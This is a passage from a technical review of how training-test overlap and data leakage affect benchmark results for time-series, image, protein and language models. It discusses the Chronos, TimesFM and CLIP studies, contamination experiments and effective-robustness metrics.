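| Page views, weekly | 0.9 |
| Page views, monthly | 0.3 |
| Weather | −0.2 |
| Air quality | 0.4 |
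| Electricity | 0.2 |
| Exchange rates | 0.5 |

The lead is clear for daily and weekly page views. For monthly page views, it is slightly smaller than for air quality, even though TimesFM had also trained on monthly page views. Training on the same kind of data is therefore at most part of the explanation.

Chronos had also trained on Wikipedia. *Chronos-2* (2025) lists 100,000 Wikipedia series in that model's training data. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports that these series have an average length of 2,741 in the original Chronos corpus. That makes about 274 million data points, less than a thousandth of the number in TimesFM's corpus. The study therefore compares heavy with light exposure to Wikipedia data, and a model with no such exposure might have done worse than Chronos.

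Weather, the only group where Chronos led, fits the same explanation. The series lengths in that list imply that WeatherBench supplied about 83 billion of the roughly 84 billion data points that *Chronos* (2024) reports for the original Chronos corpus. WeatherBench is derived from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied the weather test series. But Chronos led by only 0.2 places, and both TimesFM models also trained on GIFT-Eval's pre-training collection, which includes ERA5 series according to *FlowState* (2025).

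*Chronos* reports "in-domain" results for models trained on the earlier part of 15 datasets and tested on the last observations of each series. By that usage, page views from 2026 are in-domain for both families of models, even though neither can have memorised them.

New test data are also easiest to find in familiar domains. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used only sources that publish continuously and openly, and they point out that such sources are especially likely to be in pre-training corpora.

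### How web text changes from year to year

A later test period also changes what the test measures, because the world has changed since the training data were collected. Thomas and colleagues measured this in FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three large English corpora drawn from Common Crawl. They grouped the documents by crawl year, beginning with 2013.

Over the years, the documents became longer and easier to compress. Their mix of topics, mix of parts of speech and average embedding all moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. Within a single corpus, the average embedding eventually differed from its 2013 value by about as much as DCLM's differed from Nemotron's in 2013.

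Some of this drift comes from changes in the crawl rather than in what people write. Common Crawl expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two corpora. Text that a detector classifies as AI-generated became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the other trends had begun years earlier.

To find out how much the drift affects a model, the researchers trained a separate language model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus. They tested every model on every year of the same corpus. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

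ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Suppose a model trained on text from 2014 has a loss of 3.3 on text from 2022, while a model trained on text from 2022 has a loss of 3.1. The older model's excess loss is 0.2. If the test text were harder and both losses rose by the same amount, the difference would still be 0.2. The subtraction therefore removes the effect of the test year's general difficulty, much as ranking models on the same series does.

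Excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as the gap widened. It was also higher when the model was trained on the earlier of two years and tested on the later one than the reverse. Thomas and colleagues say only that this makes sense because time runs in one direction. A likely reason is that later text still discusses earlier events, while earlier text can't mention what hasn't happened. For example, text from 2022 contains a good deal about the events of 2014, but a model trained on text from 2014 has never encountered the word "COVID-19". The wider crawl may contribute too, since a model trained on a broad range of websites should do better on a narrower range than a model trained on the narrower range would do on the broad one.

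People always use models trained on past data to process later data, and this is the direction in which performance drops more. But the size of the effect in these experiments doesn't transfer directly to ordinary language models, because those train on data from many years at once.

### Newer data can be easier or harder

Newer tests aren't always harder, even if loss is higher on later text. Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and grouped the scores by year. Both models did better on newer articles in StreamingQA, which has questions about news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on newer papers in SCIDOCA, where a model has to work out which paper belongs at each citation in a passage.

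Neither trend is good evidence about leakage. All the StreamingQA articles are years older than the models. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses from the papers that the source paper cites, so the task would be harder for newer papers if they had longer reference lists. Newer records were also easier in the rain-gauge study, so an evaluator comparing scores before and after a model's cut-off could have missed real leakage.

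Scores on older test data also predict later scores less accurately. Thomas and colleagues found this when they tested 19 open-weight models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on 12 dated datasets. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all past years reduced the prediction error by about a third. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the age of the evaluation rose from one month to twelve. Refreshing a benchmark is therefore useful even if none of the old items have leaked.

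### TimesX, a benchmark designed to be refreshed

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced TimesX, a forecasting benchmark that combines numbers with text. It has 190 series in 19 domains. Twelve of the domains contain weekly Google search interest, and the other seven contain daily commodity prices and exchange rates. The text includes upcoming holidays, summaries of related series and descriptions of news events.

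The data run from January 2018 to October 2025, and Liu and colleagues plan to release a new version every three months. Language models with web search find the news events and check their dates. This costs about $0.70 per series for each three-month period, or roughly $130 for all 190 series. The low cost matters because a temporal hold-out stays useful only if someone keeps extending it.

By default, the benchmark scores only forecasts that start on or after 1 July 2024, which is after the training cut-offs of the models in the main comparison. For a comparison that included newer models, Liu and colleagues used only forecasts starting after January 2025. They left out monthly and quarterly series because too few observations had accumulated since the cut-offs.

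The text can also leak answers if a news item describes something that happened during the forecast period. The benchmark therefore includes only events announced before the forecast starts, and the models have no web access during the test. In a manual check of 50 events, 94% had exactly the right date, 4% were dated too late, and 2% were dated too early, which is the only error that could show the model events from the forecast period.

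Liu and colleagues also used the dates to look for leakage. They compared errors on 120 of the search series before and after June 2024, the cut-off of two language models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each score is the model's MASE relative to that of a seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.514 | 0.594 | 15.6% |
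| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

(The study gives Gemini's increase as 14.81%, which doesn't match its two scores.)

The two forecasting models make this comparison much more informative because, according to the descriptions of their training data, neither was trained on the series from either period. If the later period were harder for every model, the forecasting models' errors should have risen too, but they hardly did. This is decent evidence that the language models had an unfair advantage before their cut-off, whether they had memorized the search figures or the news that drove them. It isn't conclusive, because only the language models were given the event descriptions, which may have been less useful in the later period.

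A model can still be familiar with the domain of test data recorded after its training, even in TimesX. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) lists Google Trends, the source of TimesX's search series, as part of TimesFM-2.5's pre-training corpus. TimesFM-2.5 ranked ahead of Moirai-2.0 in all 12 search domains but behind it in six of the seven price and currency domains. Familiarity could produce this pattern, although Google Trends supplied only about 0.1% of the data points in the first TimesFM corpus. Other differences between the series could also produce it, such as search interest being more seasonal than prices.

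If the declared dates are right, the search series are free of leakage for TimesFM-2.5 and also in-domain. To test the model on an unfamiliar kind of series, an evaluator has to hold out a domain as well as a period, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend. Evaluators can do this only if developers disclose which domains their training corpora contain.

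## Experiments that vary how much training and test data overlap

Suppose a model scores 85% on test sets labelled in-domain and 60% on those labelled out-of-domain. Overlap with the training data may have caused the difference, but the in-domain sets may also be easier. Comparing two models on the same test set avoids this problem, but the models usually also differ in design, size and the rest of their training data. Similarly, Chung and Kim found that corpora with closer word frequencies give better scores, but those corpora also differed in content. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who linked TimesFM's results on Wikipedia page views to its training data, think that settling the question would take a benchmark that groups time series by which models were trained on them. Most developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to build one.

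These experiments vary the overlap while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Researchers can remove the overlapping data and retrain the model, add the test data to the training data a known number of times, or compare overlapping and non-overlapping test items that are otherwise alike. Removing or adding data requires training a model, which is expensive, but it gives direct evidence of whether overlap causes a change in test scores. Comparing similar items works on already released models, but the result can still reflect differences between the items that the researchers didn't control for.

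*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) describes CoDIT, a method that builds fine-tuning data from a collection of instructions that people had sent to chatbots. The collection overlapped with 32.5% of the prompts in one benchmark, MT-Bench, and 23.7% of those in another, AlpacaEval 2.0. When the researchers removed the instructions similar to test prompts and retrained the model, CoDIT's gains remained, so the overlap didn't explain them.

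### CLIP without the images closest to the tests

CLIP does far better on drawings than classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, possibly because its training set, LAION, contains images very similar to the test drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing those images and training CLIP again.

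The similarity of two images here is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 35% for drawings whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38 to 69% for drawings with a duplicate in LAION. Similar training images may not be the only reason for this rise, because a drawing with very similar images on the web may also be more typical, and so easier to recognise.

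To decide which images to remove, the researchers found the ImageNet training photograph most similar to each test drawing. They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that photograph was. For example, if the photograph had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image above 0.6. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after deleting near-duplicates, and added the ImageNet photographs. After the removal, each drawing's closest match in CLIP's training data was exactly as similar to it as its closest match in ImageNet.

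They repeated this for five other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models:

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
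| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Closest to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

The smaller training set can't explain the drop of 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The 8.3 million removed images were 4% of the data, and a CLIP model trained on twice as much of LAION scored just 0.8 points higher than one trained on the 200 million. Chance variation between training runs is also too small to explain the drop. Removing the few hundred thousand images closest to each of the other four test sets changed accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most 0.6 points.

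However, most of CLIP's advantage remained. A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet photographs would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP got 44.78%, about 30 points more. Researchers call this excess over what in-domain accuracy predicts "effective robustness". Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar training images matter but aren't the main reason for CLIP's success, and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of its data. The experiment supports the first conclusion well but didn't test whether scale and diversity explain the rest.

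### CLIP without renditions

If a test image was a sketch of a dog, this procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged. Removing a whole domain would have required a definition of "sketch" and a nearly perfect classifier to apply it.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* separated natural images from renditions in LAION to build a training set of each. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic textures counted as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Collages and other unclear cases counted as ambiguous. The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged to it.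 Running the classifiers on 200 million LAION images produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The remaining images were too uncertain to use.

The classifiers also showed that the earlier experiment had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. At the strict thresholds, at least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, or about 16 million. After the experiment removed 12.4 million images, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, or about 12 million.

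The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images and averaged its accuracy over five natural and seven rendition test sets. They had first removed non-natural images from the natural sets and non-renditions from the rendition sets.

| Training images | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
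| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million natural images in the training set with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the change. Adding more natural images also didn't help models trained only on them catch up with models trained on a random LAION sample. At every training set size from 4 to 57 million images, the natural-image models were about 40% as accurate as the others on most rendition test sets.

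Even 17.81% may overestimate how well CLIP performs when trained without renditions. On a separate set of labelled images, 5% of those the classifier identified as natural were ambiguous or renditions. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain nearly three million such images.

The researchers also varied the share of renditions, keeping the total fixed, to find the best mixture. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is between 1:3 and 1:1 according to their text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 according to a figure caption, so only an equal mixture fits both. In another test, they added renditions to a fixed number of natural images. The more natural images a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so it must have learned something useful about renditions from natural images, though it learned far more from each rendition.

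### How far the two CLIP studies agree

The measurements in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* are compatible with those in the earlier study, although the paper presents its result as a direct challenge to it. Removing the closest matches lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50% to 45%. Training on almost no renditions lowered average accuracy on rendition test sets from about 40% to 18%. The sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable because the training and test sets differ, but together they suggest that CLIP can recognise a drawn dog without having trained on a similar drawing of a dog, provided it has trained on plenty of other drawings. It may combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from drawings of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already raised this possibility as an open question.

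The studies do disagree about what the remaining accuracy means. The first took it as evidence that CLIP had learned more general features from large and diverse data. The second shows that much of it depended on renditions still in the training set. This explanation is better supported because the researchers varied the renditions directly. In terms of leakage, the first study removed the test items' duplicates and closest relatives, while the second also removed most of the model's familiarity with the domain.

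The claim in the second study's abstract that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-domain generalisation is too strong. The test sets have hundreds of classes, so 17.81% is much better than guessing. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of shift. On three natural test sets with harder or newly collected photographs, including ObjectNet, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as CLIP trained on all of LAION.

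### Overlap that validation data does not reveal

A model trained on additional data might do better on a test because the data overlaps with the test or because it improves the model in general. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a validation set to separate these explanations.

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Researchers use them to find protein domains, which are recurring sections of proteins and unrelated to domains of data. Proteins with a common ancestor, called homologous proteins, often have similar sequences, so a random split would put close relatives of many test proteins in the training set. Existing models were also pre-trained on such a broad range of known proteins that test proteins unrelated to the pre-training data are hard to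 find.

The researchers therefore built their own training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them, and used these for both pre-training and the later task. They varied only how much the pre-training data overlapped with the test set, keeping the model's architecture, the amount of computation and the training for the later task the same.

More overlap substantially increased sensitivity on the test set (the share of the domains present that the model found). Training loss, perplexity on the validation set and performance on the validation proteins hardly changed. If the overlapping data had made the model better at proteins in general, it should have found more domains in the validation proteins too, so this is strong evidence that overlap raised the test result without improving generalisation. A developer who monitored only training loss and validation results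 would not have noticed anything wrong.

The size of the effect can depend on the task. In *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, Szymborski and Emad (2026) found that leakage from pre-training inflated scores for predicting whether two proteins interact, but not necessarily for assigning keywords to single proteins.

### Moirai retrained without the benchmark's data

The pre-training corpus of the original Moirai forecasting models included data from some of the datasets in the GIFT-Eval benchmark. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) pre-trained a new series of Moirai models on a corpus without that overlap and compared them with the originals. On the affected datasets, the original models did better in most cases, and their advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

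*GIFT-Eval* interprets this as memorisation of training data. But the overlap came from the training portions of the datasets, so the original models may instead have learned how those series usually behave. That would also explain the effect of forecast length, because the recent observations given to every model are often enough to predict tomorrow's value but help less with values further ahead.

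The comparison also changed the whole corpus, not just the overlapping part, and Yang and colleagues point out that it had no confidence interval. They add that Meyer and colleagues reproduced the comparison, then tested indirect leakage by training a small model with and without correlated series from the test period. The error changed by about 12% on average. That is a large effect, but a released model trained on a huge corpus may respond differently from a small one built for the experiment.

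### A bound from matched rain gauges

In their rain-gauge study, published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of overlap on a released model, Chronos, without retraining it. They compared its forecasts for American rain gauges whose records were in its training corpus with its forecasts for nearby gauges in the same network whose records, as far as they could tell, were not. Both groups cover 2010 to 2014. The first group contains the 299 of 300 windows that the researchers had matched with Chronos's training files.

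The researchers first needed a measure of error that varied between models. Most days are dry, so the median forecast is usually zero whichever model makes it. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was identical for the smallest version of Chronos and each larger one on at least 97.3% of windows. They therefore used the model's own loss, summed over the 64 forecast days and an end-of-sequence marker.

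The loss was slightly higher for gauges in the corpus than for the others, though it should have been lower if training on a gauge's record had helped. For the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters, the loss averaged 139.69 nats for gauges in the corpus and 134.65 for the others.

This could hide an advantage if the gauges in the corpus were harder to forecast. The researchers measured the difficulty of each window without using any model:

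d = (average daily rain in the 64 forecast days) / (average change from one day to the next in the 512 days before)

This is the MASE of a forecast of no rain at all. It was about 5% higher for the gauges in the corpus. Yang and colleagues then fitted

loss = α + β · (1 if the gauge is in the corpus, otherwise 0) + γ · d + ε

where α is a constant, γ is the effect of difficulty and ε is the remaining variation. The gap between gauges of equal difficulty is β, and it would be negative if training on the record helped. They estimated its uncertainty by resampling the gauges 10,000 times.

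The bound is the end of the 95% interval that allows the largest effect from leakage, divided by the average loss for the gauges outside the corpus. For the 46-million-parameter version, this is 6.46/134.65, or 4.8%.

| Chronos version (parameters) | Gap before adjustment (nats) | Gap after adjustment, β (nats) | 95% interval for β | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 4.52 | 2.59 | −7.11 to 12.46 | 5.2% |
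| 46 million | 5.03 | 3.15 | −6.46 to 12.89 | 4.8% |
| 201 million | 4.66 | 2.82 | −6.32 to 12.11 | 4.9% |
| 709 million | 4.39 | 2.57 | −6.33 to 11.69 | 5.0% |

Neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so they aren't fully independent. When the researchers resampled whole areas of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, the bounds rose to between 5.2% and 5.7%. An advantage of 4.8% would mean that the model assigned about 10% more probability to the observed value on a typical day. That figure is an upper bound, and the best estimate is that the model had a disadvantage.

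The adjustment assumes that d captures the relevant differences in difficulty and affects the loss linearly. Three other measures of difficulty gave smaller bounds, from 0.8% to 3.3%. Yang and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't need a measure of difficulty. They tested five versions of Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama, whose published corpora don't list the gauges. All five also had higher losses on the gauges in Chronos's corpus, so these gauges are harder. Subtracting the other models' gap from Chronos's gave a bound of 5.8%. Hart and Pursley used a similar subtraction to bound the effect of memorising alloys at less than 1 meV/atom.

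The 5% bound makes the study look more sensitive than it was. The study would have reliably detected only a true gap of 11.5% or more, and the bound is lower because the observed difference happened to point away from leakage. The study also measured only the benefit of training on a gauge's own record, because both groups could benefit equally from what Chronos had learned about American weather in general and from other records of the same storms.

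### Planting copies in the training data

The gap could be small because models need to see a series many times before they memorise it. To test this, Yang and colleagues planted rain records in a training corpus and continued training six models on it. The corpus had 8,000 ordinary windows of 576 days, plus versions of 180 others planted between 1 and 32 times. There were three kinds of planted data:

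- exact copies of a window
- near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99 with the original
- blends, in which the original made up 30% to 70% of a mixture with another window.

Each model made ten passes over the corpus, so it trained 10 times on a window planted once and 320 times on a window planted 32 times.

All rain forecasts improve with this extra training, so the researchers compared each planted window with 400 windows they had never planted. They counted a group of ten planted windows as detectable if at least four improved by more than 95% of the unplanted ones did, or if the group's average improvement was significantly larger. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which this happened:

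| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai small | Never | Never | Never |

The smallest number of exposures tested in these runs was ten. The researchers repeated two of the runs and checked the models after every pass, which lowered the measured threshold for exact copies to 8 exposures for the larger Chronos model and 9 for TimesFM 1.0. Neither model showed a detectable effect after one exposure. The threshold therefore ranges from 8 to 80 exposures across models, except for Moirai, which showed no effect up to 320.

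Moirai trained at a learning rate ten times lower than Chronos's, so each training step changed its parameters less. But it still showed no sign of memorisation when trained at Chronos's rate, or when the researchers scored it with TimesFM's loss. This seems to conflict with *GIFT-Eval*, where Moirai benefited from overlap. A likely explanation is that a model can benefit from training on the rest of a series without memorising particular stretches of it. The training corpora of the two Moirai versions in *GIFT-Eval* also differed in more than their overlap with the test data.

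These experiments make the small gap for Chronos less surprising, since its pre-training rarely included a whole test window in one continuous stretch. Memorisation was also easier with the planted corpus than it would be in real pre-training, because planted data made up 19% of the corpus, compared with perhaps one window in ten million in a real one, and the models had no later training that could overwrite what they had memorised.

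The results for TimesFM are more worrying because it learned from near-duplicates and blends, so removing exact test items from its corpus might not be enough. Its developers also trained it on several passes over the corpus, which brings its real exposure closer to the threshold.

### One copy of a test set in a language model

Adding a single copy of a test set to the training data had a measurable effect on language models. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so one copy made up 0.2% of the smallest model's training data and 0.02% of the largest's.

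For each number of copies R, they fitted a curve to the test loss L as the amount of computation C grew:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and C₀ and α describe how fast the loss approaches it. Without any copies, E was 3.594. Almost every model trained with one or more copies had a lower loss than that, so by this estimate no amount of clean training on the same corpus could lower the loss as much as adding one copy of the test set. The estimate extrapolates far beyond five small models and may be inaccurate, but the finding that one copy lowers the loss doesn't depend on it, because every model trained without copies had a loss above 3.594.

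The percentage of problems solved, by contrast, stayed near the baseline when the training data contained up to 10 copies of the problems, then jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100 copies. The gain came from memorising exact text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the models solved at most 0.04%, however many copies they had trained on. Models this small can hardly solve competition problems, so the experiment can't show whether contamination would help a capable model in ways other than memorisation.

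Later training changed the effect of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained the models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, the loss of uncontaminated models fell, but the loss of heavily contaminated models rose. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set. It raised the test loss of models that had seen more copies, apparently because these models forgot some of the solutions they had memorised. A score that gets worse after relevant fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of contamination.

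Choosing each token more randomly also weakened memorisation. At 1,000 copies, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score about 40-fold, to the level of uncontaminated models. One unlikely token can make a model depart from a memorised solution.

### Why one copy mattered in one study and not the other

Repetition explains part of the difference. One copy of the MATH test set exposed a language model to every full solution once. Chronos's pre-training almost never included a whole rain-gauge window, so the 5% bound applies to much weaker exposure. But repetition can't explain why Yang and colleagues also found no effect after one full exposure to a planted window.

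The amount of test data can probably explain why the results differ. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the loss over 5,000 problems, while each planted group had only ten windows. In the 46-million-parameter Chronos model, the improvement of unplanted windows had a standard deviation of 10.67 nats. The average of ten such windows would vary by about 3.4 nats by chance, or 2.5% of a typical loss, and a difference had to be several times that size to be significant. An effect of a few per cent after one exposure could easily have gone unnoticed. The difference in sample size also helps reconcile Schaeffer and colleagues' result with the poor record of membership inference on single texts.

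Both studies measured loss, so the choice of metric doesn't explain why only one of them detected a single exposure. It does affect what the results mean for benchmarks, because a small amount of leakage can be measurable without changing the score that a leaderboard reports. With one copy of MATH, the loss fell but the models solved no more problems. On the rain gauges, MASE would hardly have changed whatever the models had memorised.

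Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because the two studies used models of similar sizes. Within each study, larger models memorised more readily. At 20 exposures, 80% of the exact copies stood out in the larger Chronos model and 40% in the smaller one. Current language models are far larger than any of these, which should make them more sensitive to a single copy. But they also train on far more new text. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, new text weakened the effect, and it did so more readily in the larger models. Neither study shows which influence is stronger at the scale of current models.

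## How the labels change the comparison of models

One model can outscore another because it is better, or because more of the test data resembles its training data. A table that labels each dataset as in-domain or out-of-domain for each model helps evaluators distinguish these two explanations. They can limit the comparison to datasets where the models' labels match, adjust scores on shifted data for in-domain accuracy, or train every model on the same task before testing, and each method can change which model seems best.

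### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator asks two models questions about four subjects and labels each subject separately for each model.

| Questions about | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 90, in-domain | 76, out-of-domain | 14 |
| Biology | 78, in-domain | 74, moderately out-of-domain | 4 |
| Tax | 60, moderately out-of-domain | 64, moderately out-of-domain | −4 |
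| Sailing | 52, out-of-domain | 58, out-of-domain | −6 |
| Mean | 70 | 68 | 2 |

A leaderboard would rank model A first, but A leads only on geography and biology, where it had trained on more similar data than model B. B leads on tax and sailing, where both models have the same label.

Averaging each model's own out-of-domain scores doesn't solve the problem, because the two averages cover different subjects. A's average of 52 covers only sailing, while B's average of 67 also includes geography, which may be an easier subject. B leads by 15 points on these averages, but by 6 points on sailing, the one subject that is out-of-domain for both models.

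Comparing the models on one dataset removes differences in difficulty, and requiring the same label removes much of the difference in familiarity. But this may leave little data. Here the evaluator keeps two of the four subjects, and with ten models there might be no subject with the same label for all of them. The labels are also coarse. With the earlier cut-offs of 10% and 50%, models with shares of 45% and 12% on tax would get the same label.

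A is the better choice for answering geography questions, whatever the reason for its higher score, but someone with questions about a subject that neither model trained on has some reason to prefer B. The table doesn't prove that familiarity with geography caused A's lead there.

### The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores

The generalisation gap is a model's in-domain score minus its out-of-domain score. For A, it is 84 − 52 = 32 points. B has no in-domain subject in this test, so the evaluator can't compute a gap for it.

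A small gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results can come from poor in-domain performance as well as from good generalisation. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with its benchmark, GMD, which tests models that predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. In its Fragment Combination task, the training molecules have either two acid groups or two amine groups, and the withheld molecules have one of each. The in-domain test uses new arrangements of the training molecules' atoms. The table gives the average error in meV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

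| Model | In-domain error | Out-of-domain error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, trained only on the task | 5.3 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
| UMA-Small, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 21.5 | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| MACE-MP-0 Medium, pre-trained only | 163.0 | 165.3 | 1.0 |

MACE has the largest gap and is also the most accurate model on the withheld molecules. MACE-MP-0 Medium has almost no gap because its predictions are poor for both kinds of molecule.

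The gap can also widen while a model improves. Nourollah and colleagues fine-tuned MACE-MP-0 Small for 25 passes over the data and for 2,000. Longer training lowered the out-of-domain error on all four tasks where they tested both versions, but the in-domain error fell faster, so the average ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.6. (The study reports a rise to 3.0, but that average includes a fifth task on which it did not test the 25-pass version.)

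An easy shifted test set can also make the gap small. In GMD's Fragment Fusion task, the training molecules include alcohols and aldehydes, and the withheld ones are carboxylic acids, whose acid group combines parts of both. Without any fine-tuning, MACE-MP-0 Medium had an error of 162.2 on the training molecules and 139.4 on the withheld ones, so the withheld molecules were probably easier for it. Hart and Pursley matched alloys by stability to deal with the same kind of problem.

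Nourollah and colleagues instead argue that the errors are similar because neither kind of molecule is really out-of-domain for the pre-trained model. Small organic molecules of both kinds, they say, are well within the range of typical pre-training data. But similar errors could also mean that both kinds are equally unfamiliar, and errors this large fit that explanation at least as well. Nourollah and colleagues are right that GMD's labels refer only to the fine-tuning data.

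### Effective robustness

Models with higher in-domain accuracy usually also do better on shifted data. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what this trend predicts. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020, and *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) describes how to calculate it.

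The evaluator first tests many baseline models on an in-domain set and a shifted set. Plotted directly, the two accuracies tend to follow a curve, because neither can exceed 100%. The logit transformation turns this into something close to a straight line:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is an accuracy between 0 and 1. The evaluator fits a line to the baseline models,

logit(shifted accuracy) = w · logit(in-domain accuracy) + b

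and converts the line's predictions back into accuracies. If β(x) is the predicted accuracy on the shifted set for a model with in-domain accuracy x, the effective robustness of model f is the residual:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(in-domain accuracy of f)

Suppose the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −0.8, and we want to compare two models:

| | In-domain accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
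|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 70% | 10 | 64.2% | 5.8 |
| Second model | 90% | 80% | 10 | 80.2% | −0.2 |

The first model has 80% in-domain accuracy and the second has 90%, and both score 10 points lower on the shifted data. That gap is unusually small for a model with 80% in-domain accuracy but normal for one with 90%, so only the first model has effective robustness. The second is still more accurate on the shifted data, so it is the better choice for that data.

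Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness throughout fine-tuning. Image classifiers pre-trained on large datasets had a lot of it partway through, but gradually lost it as their accuracy rose on both test sets. Choosing the version with the highest effective robustness would therefore have meant choosing a less accurate model.

The method works only if the baseline models follow a clear trend. On some shifts they don't, and sometimes the models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse on the shifted data.

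### Effective robustness with several in-domain test sets

The calculation also assumes that the in-domain test set is in-domain for every model. Early comparisons of CLIP with ordinary image classifiers used ImageNet as the in-domain test set, although the CLIP models had trained on captioned web images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of in-domain test set can reverse the result.

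Researchers trained one group of models on ImageNet and another on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models mostly did better on ImageNet-V2 when the groups were compared at equal accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when the comparison was at equal accuracy on a YFCC test set. In each case, the models that seemed more robust were those trained on a different kind of data from the in-domain test set. Such models do relatively badly on that test set, which lowers their predicted accuracy on the shifted data and so raises the residual.

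Shi and colleagues' solution is to use an in-domain test set for each training distribution. With accuracies x and y on two such sets, the prediction becomes

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This method fits a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's distance from the plane's prediction. The plane is fitted to models trained on different amounts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. LAION and YFCC have captions instead of class labels, so their test sets were made by matching captions with the names of ImageNet classes.

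The table gives the average effective robustness of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION, in percentage points:

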